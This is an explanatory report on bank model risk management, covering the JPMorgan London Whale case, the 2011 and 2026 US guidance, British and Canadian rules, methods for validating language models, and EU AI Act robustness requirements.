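The central idea is effective challenge, meaning critical review by informed, objective people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. The Federal Reserve and OCC said reviewers need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them, and enough influence to force a change. The agencies did not think a model's users could do this alone, because users rarely question a result that benefits them. JPMorgan's traders, for example, complained about the old model when it restricted them but had no reason to complain about the new one.

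JPMorgan did have an independent group of reviewers, but they had little influence. They approved the new value-at-risk model although they still had questions about how it worked. After the losses, OCC examiners found that the bank was using 40 value-at-risk models that the group had rejected. The Chief Investment Office had used an earlier model for several years without the required approval, because its developers never sent the documents the reviewers asked for and the reviewers did not report this to senior management. The examiners concluded that the group could not provide effective challenge.

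The 2011 guidance divides validation, the independent check that a model is sound and fit for its use, into three parts. In the first, an assessment of conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the theory, data and assumptions behind the model and compare it with alternatives. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply, and try extreme inputs to find where the model breaks down.

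The second part, ongoing monitoring, continues for as long as the bank uses the model. It includes checking that the data are still accurate and that the code does what its designer intended. The agencies warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk". Recalculating a few of JPMorgan's rate changes by hand would have revealed the wrong formula. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which means comparing the model's results with another model's. The bank should find out what causes any large gap, though a gap doesn't prove that either model is wrong. Banks should also record how often staff override a model. If the overrides usually improve the results, the model probably needs repair.

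Outcomes analysis, the third part, compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Backtesting is one form, and it uses data from a period that was not used to build the model. When a bank revises a model, it should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes, and if the new version does no better, the bank should probably keep working on it. JPMorgan's new model would have had trouble passing this test once the losses started.

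The agencies applied the same principles to models that a bank buys. The seller should provide test results and explain where the model is unreliable, and the bank should compare the model's output with its own experience. If the seller keeps the code secret, the bank has to rely more on benchmarking and on varying the inputs. The bank also needs a plan in case the model becomes unavailable.

The Federal Reserve and OCC considered validation important in good times, when loss estimates tend to become too optimistic and recent data contain little stress. They also cautioned that choosing an extreme point on a model's probability distribution is not safe if the distribution is wrong, which was the mistake behind the 25-sigma days of 2007. Banks could hold extra capital against model errors, but should not use this as an excuse to leave the errors uncorrected.

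This guidance covered the right problems and was in force before JPMorgan made the first trade. Almost everything that went wrong involved the bank not following it, but supervisors didn't find that out until after the bank had lost the money.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance with a much shorter text, SR 26-2. They did not ask for public comments beforehand, though they had not in 2011 either, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

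| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Refers to "supervisory expectations" | Non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism |
| Banks | All sizes, though the FDIC used a $1 billion threshold from 2017 | Mainly those with more than $30 billion of assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Only complex ones, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set frequency |
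| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are scarce, with other controls | Possible for reasons such as "an urgent business need", with other controls |
| Independence of reviewers | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Enough independence to be objective |
| Board of directors | The board or its delegates review policies every year | Clear roles, with no specific duties for the board |
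| Bought-in models | Evidence from the seller and a contingency plan | Understanding and monitoring, with no mention of a contingency plan |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The new text has a clearer method for deciding which models matter. A bank judges a model's overall risk by its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk depends on factors such as the model's complexity, assumptions and data quality. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output. A simple formula that prices $50 billion of mortgages has low inherent risk but high materiality, while an elaborate program that decides which customers receive a brochure is the reverse. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

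As under the 2011 guidance, banks should also consider model risk in aggregate. For example, ten models might all assume that house prices can't fall nationwide. If that assumption is wrong, all ten will be wrong at once, and a reviewer who looks at them separately may never notice that they share it.

A more substantial change concerns conceptual soundness. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now accept that, for some models, benchmarking or interpretability measures, such as how much each input contributed to a prediction, may be more practical than evaluating the theory. This is a sensible concession to machine learning, because a program that predicts defaults from hundreds of variables may work well even if no economic theory explains why it combines them as it does. But benchmarking is weaker evidence than it looks if both models were trained on data from the same calm decade,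 because their predictions will agree and may both fail in a crisis. The 2011 guidance warned banks not to take too much comfort from such agreement, and the new guidance does not repeat the warning.

JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count as a model under the 2026 definition because, although it ran on spreadsheets, it applied statistical theory and went well beyond simple arithmetic. But the agencies removed most of the advice that best fitted the case. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists checks of computer code, parallel tests of old and new models, and the analysis of overrides among the details removed. The allowance for using a model before validation when the business need is urgent is also risky, because staff who are over their trading limit have a reason to treat a model with a lower risk estimate as urgent.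 The agencies do expect a bank to add controls, such as limits on the model's use, until validation is complete.

A footnote makes an exception to the promise of no criticism. Supervisors can still act against violations of the law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. OCC examiners used almost the same phrase about JPMorgan's value-at-risk models in 2012, after a loss of billions, and they could probably reach the same conclusion today. But an examiner who finds that a validation report is missing before anything has gone wrong now has to argue that the bank's practices are unsafe. Previously, the examiner only had to point out that the bank had departed from the guidance.

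Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI stays in scope, so a bank that uses machine learning to predict defaults should follow the guidance for that model. The guidance does not cover a language model that drafts the bank's credit reports, and the bank's general risk management should determine what controls that model needs. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI. Examiners now also have a framework from the OCC (2026) for what it calls "Super Intelligence".

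### Arguments for and against the change

Banks had complained for years that examiners treated the 2011 guidance as a checklist. Orrick reports that, according to the industry and recent comments from the OCC, people were applying it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The text supports this complaint, since it called for a review of every model at least once a year but allowed that review to simply confirm that earlier checks were still good enough. Even so, the OCC had to tell community banks in 2025 that the guidance did not require them to validate their models annually. A fixed schedule also reduces safety, because skilled reviewers who spend a month on a trivial model have a month less for an important one.

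Critics have concentrated on AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that bankers have to solve many of the problems of AI agents for themselves. It cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but hardly anyone used the technology in 2021, so the figure isn't very informative. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators consider the technology too fast-moving for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must still address its risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more relaxed, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners have tools they can use without new rules.

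Whether examiners will use their tools is part of a wider dispute. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because she feared the policies would hamper the response to growing AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

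The agencies' case for dropping rigid schedules is stronger than their case for leaving out generative AI. The agencies themselves say that inherent risk rises with a model's complexity and number of assumptions, so a new and poorly understood technology should get more attention than an old one. Including generative AI would not have tied banks to outdated rules, because the guidance is general and nonbinding. A better reason for the exclusion is that much of the guidance, including the part on outcomes analysis, is written for models that produce numbers rather than text.

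### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian supervisors cover AI in their general rules for models. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its statement SS1/23 in May 2023, which took effect on 17 May 2024. It is aimed at banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover the identification and ranking of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a model's known weaknesses.

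The British definition of a model is wider than either American one because the output may be qualitative. A system that sorts customers' complaints by topic could therefore count as a model even though it produces no estimate. SS1/23 does not exempt AI. When banks rate a model's complexity, they should consider whether anyone can explain its results. They also need to watch models that adjust themselves as new data arrive. A named senior manager must be responsible for model risk management across the bank, whereas the American agencies have just removed most of what they used to ask of boards and senior managers.

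Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to banks and insurers, large and small, though each may adapt its efforts to its size and risks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and covers methods that turn data into "results", which is broad enough to include language models. Under the guideline, institutions should consider a model's autonomy when they rate its risk.

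A bank that operates in all three countries may therefore have to treat the same customer-service chatbot in three different ways. In Britain it should ask whether the chatbot meets the definition of a model and, if so, validate it. In Canada it has until May 2027 to prepare for similar expectations. In the United States it can leave the chatbot out of its model risk programme if its other controls are adequate. The British and Canadian rules can cover the chatbot, but they don't explain in much detail how a reviewer could show that it is sound.

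### Does model risk management reduce losses?

There is little evidence on whether good model reviewers prevent losses. The London Whale shows that a bank can lose billions when its reviewers are weak, but it is a single case. Nobody knows how many similar losses good reviewers have prevented elsewhere, because when a reviewer rejects a bad model, the loss doesn't happen and the bank has no reason to tell anyone. Banks also keep their validation reports private, and the 2011 guidance applied to large American banks all at once, which left researchers without a similar group of banks for comparison.

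The closest research, Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), covers risk management in general and did not measure model validation separately. It scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk departments, using signs of status such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. This fits the idea that reviewers need influence as well as skill, but the study can't prove that the risk departments made the difference, because cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and avoid dangerous loans.

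## Validating general-purpose AI by the rules for bank models

Although American supervisors left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance, banks still have to decide whether a particular language model is safe to use. They can start with the three parts of validation, but each depends on the reviewer knowing what the model is for.

### Giving a general model a fixed purpose

A general-purpose model can be used for many things, so someone has to choose a purpose before anyone can check whether the model is fit for it. Reviewers of a value-at-risk model don't have this problem, because the model has only one purpose and they know what a wrong answer would look like.

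The bank can choose it. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI whose first component is "defined purpose and permitted use". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may write down before it starts using a system and after any major change:

- what the system is designed to do, and what it is not designed to do
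- who or what may start it
- which data and other systems it may use
- which actions it can take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer questions about existing mortgages. The system can read the customer's own mortgage account but can't move money, and it must refer the customer to a member of staff if they are struggling to pay. The reviewer can then test how often it quotes the wrong balance or fails to refer a customer in difficulty, but couldn't have tested whether the model is sound in general.

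Some of these limits are more reliable than others. If the bank never connects the system to its payment software, no prompt can make it send a payment. An instruction to discuss only mortgages is weaker, because the model may fail to follow it or a user may find a way around it. Reviewers should therefore rely mainly on limits that other software enforces.

A crisis can also change what people use the system for. If a rumour spreads that the bank is failing, customers will ask the mortgage assistant whether their savings are safe, especially at night when nobody answers the telephone. A validation based on mortgage questions gives no evidence about how well the system answers questions about savings. The bank can tell the system to pass such questions to staff, but it then needs enough staff to answer them.

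### The Comptroller's framework

The OCC's framework *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, mostly deals with the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Following a recent executive order, it uses "super intelligence" for everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers ordinary chatbots, although it usually means AI that is far more capable than people. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and had a person review, edit and approve it.

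The framework has 16 components, grouped under six headings:

| Heading | What examiners consider |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for the purpose |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep its critical work going |
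| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work |

Under this framework, a bank may rank its uses of AI by the consequences of a failure, how much agency it gives the AI, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

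The April guidance, by contrast, counts a model's complexity as part of its inherent risk. Complexity is a reasonable warning sign when a bank compares a short formula with an elaborate one. It is less useful for comparing language models, because they are all extremely complex and the same model may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. The OCC's ranking is better suited to language models.

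The ranking may still miss risks that many uses share. A bank might have fifty low-risk uses of AI that all depend on one developer's model, and a fault in that model could affect all fifty at once. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the OCC says it is not implying that banks must add up their AI risks. It does mention dependencies between systems as a factor in the ranking, and says managers may want reports on concentrations. But a bank that files each use under credit, compliance or operations could easily overlook that they all depend on the same developer.

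Morrison Foerster reports that some of the usual principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for development, validation and monitoring. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the consequences of the model's use, how fast the model changes, how much its answers vary, and how far the bank relies on outside suppliers. The range and rigour of testing may also depend on how important the use is. A model that changes every month needs more frequent checks, but a bank could also cite the constant changes as a reason not to check it thoroughly.

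The framework places no obligations on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Many will probably do so anyway, since they can use it to anticipate an examiner's questions. The 2011 guidance also began as nonbinding advice, but American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later concluded that it was in effect a rule.

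The organisation that represents state regulators published its own guide for examiners in September 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many small ones to which the April guidance hardly applies. In May, the consultancy Protiviti (2026) still described the federal agencies' promised request for information on AI as forthcoming.

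### Conceptual soundness without a theory

A reviewer of an ordinary credit model can ask why income should predict repayment, and whether the formula gives income a sensible weight. A large language model contains billions of numbers that its developer set by training, and nobody can justify them one by one. The developer may also keep the training data secret, so the reviewer can't check whether the data suit the task.

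The bank can much more easily examine what it has built around the model, including the instructions it gives the model, the documents the model can consult, and the rules for when a person takes over. Many errors start there. A mortgage assistant with access only to last year's interest rates may quote them accurately and still mislead customers. Orrick reports that the April guidance asks banks to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments they make to bought-in models. The guidance doesn't apply to language models, but this advice fits them well.

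Reviewers can also use an older technique, which is to change the input slightly and see whether the output changes sharply. This is harder with a language model because it picks its words partly at random, so a difference between two answers may be due to chance rather than to the change in the prompt.

### Treating answers as a distribution

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, offer a way to separate the two. They work at a Spanish bank and a Spanish insurer, and their method needs only the model's answers, so a bank can apply it to a model whose inner workings it can't see:

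1. Choose the task and the model, and fix the prompt and the settings.
2. Run the prompt many times, each time in a new session, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "medium risk" and "moderate risk", and calculate each group's share of the total.
4. Change the prompt and repeat the process.
5. Measure how far the shares have moved.

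The change in the prompt may be a slight rewording, a plausible user addition, personal details such as age or sex, or a stress scenario. A slight rewording should barely change the answers. If personal details change them, the reviewer has to find out why. Garcia-Lorite and Merino call any such difference "bias" and use "discrimination" only for one that leaves a particular group worse off.

They use two measures of movement. If p is an answer's share under the original prompt and q is its share under the new one, then:

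total variation distance = ½ × sum over all answers of |p − q|

This is the proportion of answers that would have to change to turn one set of shares into the other. It is zero if the two sets are identical and one if they have no answers in common.

The other measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, also runs from zero to one. It uses relative entropy, the measure of closeness in Glasserman and Xu's search over models, but compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them, m = (p + q) ÷ 2:

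Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q ÷ m)

The midpoint includes every answer in either set, so the result stays finite even if an answer appears under only one of the prompts.

In one of their demonstrations, a model classifies a borrower with a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, for whom the correct answer is "Medium risk". They ran the prompt 100 times in each setting. The table illustrates the calculation with invented counts for a test like this. It assumes that wrongly answering "High" costs the bank £200 in lost business and wrongly answering "Low" costs it £1,000 in expected loan losses.

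| | Original prompt | Prompt mentions rising unemployment | Prompt mentions a long-standing customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low risk" | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| "Medium risk" | 95 | 70 | 70 |
| "High risk" | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Total variation distance from original | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from original | – | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Average cost per answer | £10 | £60 | £260 |

Both changes move a quarter of the answers, so the total variation distance is the same. The divergence is larger for the long-standing customer because "Low risk" never appeared under the original prompt. The costs show the bank whether a change is harmful, which neither measure does. These costs are more than four times as high for the long-standing customer as for rising unemployment.

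A stable model may also be wrong. If it answered "High risk" every time, both distances would be zero even though every answer would be an error. When the correct answer is known, the reviewer can compare the model's shares with a distribution that gives that answer 100%. The total variation distance then equals the error rate, which rises from 5% to 30% in the example.

With the shares in the first column, chance alone would make two batches of 100 runs of the same prompt differ by about 0.025 on average. A distance of 0.25 is far too large to be due to chance, but a reviewer could conclude almost nothing from a distance of 0.03. Garcia-Lorite and Merino estimate the uncertainty by bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the recorded answers and measuring how much the result varies.

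They acknowledge that the method has limits. Rare answers may not appear in the sample. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 90% chance of being absent from 100 runs, and by the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a failure only put the failure rate below about 3%. Reviewers also can't confirm that the runs are independent when a developer runs the model on its own computers. Someone also has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and grouping them differently can change the distances.

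A more serious limit for use in a crisis is that reviewers can test only the prompts they think of. Garcia-Lorite and Merino accept that nobody can anticipate every relevant change before a system is in use. A stress scenario in their method is a prompt that somebody wrote, so it has the same weakness as the scenarios in a bank's stress test. The method can accurately measure how a model responds to news of rising unemployment, but it won't show how the model responds to a closed strait if no reviewer thinks to ask about one.

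### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A bank can do outcomes analysis for the borrower test because it eventually learns who defaulted. But defaults may take years, and by then the bank may have replaced the model several times. It could still learn about the task from the old results, but much less about the current model.

When a language model drafts a credit report, there is no such outcome to wait for. The bank can ask experienced staff to grade a sample, or use another language model as the grader. Using a model is cheaper, but it may share the faults of the model it grades.

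Staff corrections are another source of evidence. The 2011 guidance told banks to record how often people override a model, and a bank could also record how much of each draft its staff rewrite. If they normally change one draft in twenty and suddenly start changing one in five, something has probably gone wrong. The measure may fail in a crisis, because staff with hundreds of drafts to approve may read them less carefully, and the number of corrections could fall just when the drafts are getting worse.

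### When the supplier changes the model

A bank usually decides when to replace its own value-at-risk model, but a company that rents a language model may have little say. *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026), from the software-testing podcast AI in Testing Daily, describes a recent case at GitHub, a platform for storing and developing code. GitHub withdrew three language models from the business versions of its coding assistant and recommended newer ones. Customers on the default settings got the replacements automatically, but software that customers had tied to one of the old models by name would stop working.

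Both arrangements create problems for a bank. If it accepts automatic replacements, the supplier may replace the validated model overnight, and the old test results would lose their value. If it insists on a particular version, the system behaves as tested until the supplier withdraws that version, and then stops working. A named version with a long notice period would be better than either, if the supplier will agree to one.

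The bank can at least prepare its tests in advance. Garcia-Lorite and Merino say that their results apply only to the model, prompt and settings they tested, so each new version needs a new test. A bank with 40 standard prompts could run each one 100 times on the old and new versions and look for large distances between their answers. That takes 8,000 runs, or 4,000 if the bank has kept the old results. A program can run the prompts and measure the distances, and reviewers can then concentrate on the prompts whose answers changed most.

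This catches changes on familiar tasks, but it can't replace a long record of use. Under the bank rules, supervisors need far more than 250 trading days to tell a good value-at-risk model from a slightly bad one. A language model that its supplier replaces every few months may never be in use long enough to build a comparable record. Even if the previous version came through the last disruption well, nobody can be sure that the new one would do the same.

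Orrick reports that under the April guidance, the principles of model risk management still apply when a seller won't provide information or a bank can't validate the product. For a language model, the bank would then have to rely mainly on its own tests, limits on use, and monitoring.

### Checks while the system runs

Because testing before release can never cover everything, Garcia-Lorite and Merino recommend continued validation and controls that operate while the system is in use. They cite Szpruch and colleagues (2026), who emphasize controls and continuous monitoring of deployed systems.

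A test before release estimates how often the model gives bad answers to a chosen set of prompts, while a check during use examines the answer to a real prompt, including one that nobody expected. In the borrower example, a few lines of ordinary code could compare the model's answer with the debt-to-income ratio and stop any answer that breaks the bank's rule. If 1% of answers were wrong and the check caught nine in ten of them, one answer in a thousand would be wrong and still get through. This works only if the check and the model fail on different cases. A second language model used as the check may make the same mistake on the same misleading document, and would then catch far fewer errors.

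It is also easier to write a software check for an impossible interest rate than for advice that would be sensible in a normal week but disastrous during a bank run.

The Morrison Foerster summary distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Approval is safer for a rare and important decision, while monitoring is more practical for thousands of small ones. Both depend on the number of cases staying manageable. If five reviewers can each approve 100 answers a day and a crisis produces 5,000 requests in one day, either 4,500 customers wait or the reviewers stop reading properly. A bank that relies on human approval should therefore test the approval process at crisis volumes, in addition to testing the model. Under the OCC's framework, examiners should also consider whether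 important systems have fallback procedures.

Monitors have to look for rare events as well as changes in average performance. A mortgage assistant could become slightly more accurate overall and still start giving dangerous advice to the few customers who are about to lose their homes. The OCC's framework mentions both rare events and changes in the average, which is an improvement on a simple accuracy score. But a rare failure gives monitors very few examples to learn from, and even the first may do serious harm.

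### Three lines of defence at AI developers

A bank can validate its own use of a model, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or which warnings the developer's staff raised. The developer would need its own form of effective challenge. Banks commonly organise challenge as three lines of defence. The first line is the managers who take a risk and have to control it. The second is risk and compliance staff, including model validators, who challenge those managers. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the first two lines do their jobs. The auditors report to the board of directors so that the executives they criticise can't easily silence them.

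Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied this structure to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be the first line. A risk management team, supported by specialists in areas such as security and ethics, would be the second, and an internal audit team would be the third. Schuett expects the structure to expose risks that nobody is responsible for and to give the board a source of information besides management.

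*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* argues that auditors could identify safety practices that exist on paper but don't work, and could act as a contact point for whistleblowers. It also acknowledges that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can co-opt them, and that they find only the problems they can recognise. This last limitation matters more at an AI company than at a bank, because bank auditors have decades of known failures to learn from.

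JPMorgan had model reviewers and auditors in 2012, but the reviewers approved the faulty model in a hurry, with some of their questions unanswered. An AI company that copied this structure would have effective challenge only if its reviewers were able and willing to delay a release until they had answers.

Published policies from 2025 show parts of this structure at several developers:

- OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviewed evidence on dangerous capabilities and advised the company's leaders. The leaders made the decision, and a committee of the board oversaw them.
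- Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out its safety policy, and promised an outside review of its compliance about once a year.
- Microsoft placed its policy for advanced models under its existing internal audit and board oversight.

Of these, Microsoft's arrangement is closest to a conventional third line. An advisory group inside the company is more like a second line, and its independence depends on what happens when its advice would delay an important product, which can't be determined from a policy document. Bank supervisors can inspect validation files and interview reviewers, as OCC examiners did at JPMorgan, but outsiders know much less about how AI developers treat their reviewers.

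Guidance for developers has moved in the same direction. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set limits on acceptable risk and check against them before deciding whether to proceed with a major stage of development or a release. Its recommended controls include independent auditing. It also suggests that developers and the companies using their models divide the work according to who has the information and ability to act. On that principle, a developer should test the model for dangerous capabilities, while a bank should test whether it handles the bank's customers properly.

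OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, addresses an earlier stage in the process. It calls for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. The company would like this documentation eventually to become a safety case, a full argument backed by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that matching those industries' rigour will be hard. A safety case could give reviewers something definite to challenge. But if the team that wants to continue the training also writes and approves the safety case, the review will resemble JPMorgan's hurried approval of its own new model.

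Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining companies' internal evaluation with assessment by qualified outsiders and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Banks have long had outside reviewers, but the JPMorgan case shows that supervisors can still act too late to prevent a loss.

### Can anyone validate a model without a fixed use?

Harker thinks the principles carry over and trusts examiners' existing tools. Garcia-Lorite and Merino likewise argue that language models complicate risk management without making its principles obsolete. Much of the evidence supports them. A bank can define a use, list the worst errors, test for them, monitor the results and give reviewers the power to object, all without a theory of how the model works.

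The opposing argument is that a model without a stated use can't pass or fail validation, if validation means showing that a model is fit for its stated use. A developer might report that its model answered 95% of a large set of test questions correctly, but a hospital and a bank still wouldn't know how it would perform on their own work. On this view, applying the language of validation to the general model gives people unwarranted confidence. American Banker takes a middle position, accepting that the old rules fitted language models badly but warning that removing them without a replacement is dangerous.

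The objection is right about general claims of soundness, but it is weaker for specific dangers. A developer can't list every use of its model, but it can name some outcomes that would be unacceptable in any use, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It can test for those without knowing who will use the model. But the results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested, which is why Barrett and colleagues tell developers to keep track of important risks they can't yet measure.

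Good advice in a crisis is harder to test for in this way, because what counts as good depends on who is asking and what is happening. A bank can avoid the problem by limiting its assistant to mortgages and sending everything else to staff. A general-purpose chatbot open to the public has no such limit, so in an emergency people may use it for something nobody has validated.

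## Robustness requirements in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a company that supplies a "high-risk" AI system to state what the system is for, and most of the company's other duties depend on that statement. The Act also requires robustness, the ability of an AI system to keep working acceptably under errors, faults or changed conditions.

High-risk systems include many used in hiring, law enforcement, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. General-purpose models come under separate rules.

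### What Articles 9 and 15 ask for

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows that Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. In more detail:

- The provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, along with the measure used.
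- The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both its own and those in its surroundings.
- The provider may achieve this with technical redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan.
- If the system keeps learning in use, the provider has to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, software that predicts where power lines will fail may send inspectors mainly to one region. They find more faults there because they look harder, and the software learns to send even more of them.
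- The system must withstand attackers who, for instance, corrupt its training data or design inputs to mislead it.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these duties. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that robustness means little until someone specifies what has to stay stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand. They compare two programs that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer program against six kinds of deliberate attack, while they trained the tuberculosis program on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Passing one of these tests would be little evidence that a program could pass the other.

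Article 9 requires a risk management process in which the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimates them, and takes measures until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also take account of risks that emerge once the system is in use. Before release, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Setting the threshold first is useful because a provider that has already seen the results can pick one that its system meets. But the Act does not specify whether the threshold should be 95% or 99.99%.

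AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, describes a possible robustness test in a non-binding guide. The system sorts complaints into true and false. The tester selects equal numbers of each, changes 5% of the words at random, and measures how much the system's answers vary. AESIA notes that the guarantees from such a test are local, so they don't extend to untested cases. A failure without precedent is likely to be far from all the tested cases.

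### How the stated purpose limits the duty

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider describes this use in the instructions, the technical documents and any sales material. A company that advertises its software for "any emergency" therefore takes on a wider duty than one that promises help with routine faults.

A provider can't avoid all responsibility by describing a system's purpose narrowly, because it also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. This covers use outside the stated purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If the manual rules out emergency use but tired staff would obviously keep using the software in an emergency, the provider has to estimate that risk.

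Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It may therefore exclude a risk that arises because many organisations rely on the same system, if nothing in the system's design could remove that risk.

Limits like these are normal in product safety law, since no company can test for every possible event. But the law requires providers to prepare only for what a reasonable person could foresee, so it excludes much of what Knight called uncertainty, including some of the crises that worry stress testers.

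### An electricity grid without a precedent

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power when voltage rose on the grid and generators disconnected one after another, which pushed the voltage higher still. Investigators for Europe's grid operators knew of no earlier European blackout with this cause. The blackout was not an AI failure, but an AI system trained only on records of earlier European blackouts would have had no example of this kind.

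Suppose a company sells software that recommends how control-room staff should reroute power after a fault. The Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity among its high-risk uses. A 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component", so software that only reduces a grid's running costs normally does not count. Software that prevents dangerous overloads still counts, as does any component whose failure would endanger health and safety.

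The company states that its software is intended for failures of one or two large parts of the grid. A grid with 1,000 such parts has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. If each simulation takes one second, a computer can test the single failures in 17 minutes and the pairs in six days, but the groups of three would take more than five years. The company decides in advance that the software must recommend a safe action in 99.9% of cases. It then tests all the single failures and pairs, and the software passes, but it could still give unsafe advice in up to 500 of those cases.

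A year later, voltages start to follow a pattern that nobody has seen before and that the company's simulator can't reproduce. The table shows where the company's duties under the Act would have ended.

| | What the provider had to do | What the Act required of nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the software for its stated purpose, against thresholds chosen in advance | Test a kind of failure that nobody could reasonably foresee |
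| Misuse | Estimate the risk if staff predictably go beyond the stated purpose | Rehearse a national blackout with real staff |
| Instructions | State the level of robustness tested, and known or foreseeable conditions that could change it | Describe performance in unknown conditions |
| Human control | Let staff override the software or stop it safely | Show that staff could run the grid without it in such a crisis |
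| Records | Build in automatic logs, and keep those under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs until the next crisis |

Article 15 goes further than the duty to test because it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", with no exception for unforeseeable situations. A recital, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, says that high-risk systems should withstand "unexpected situations", among other things. It also suggests that a system could safely interrupt its own operation when it goes outside predetermined boundaries. The Act therefore addresses unexpected situations through design and hardly at all through testing. Even if the software had passed every required test, an authority could object that it kept giving confident advice about voltages far outside its tested range.

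Even after the software stops safely, the grid may not be safe, because the staff have to decide what to do within minutes without the tool they are used to.

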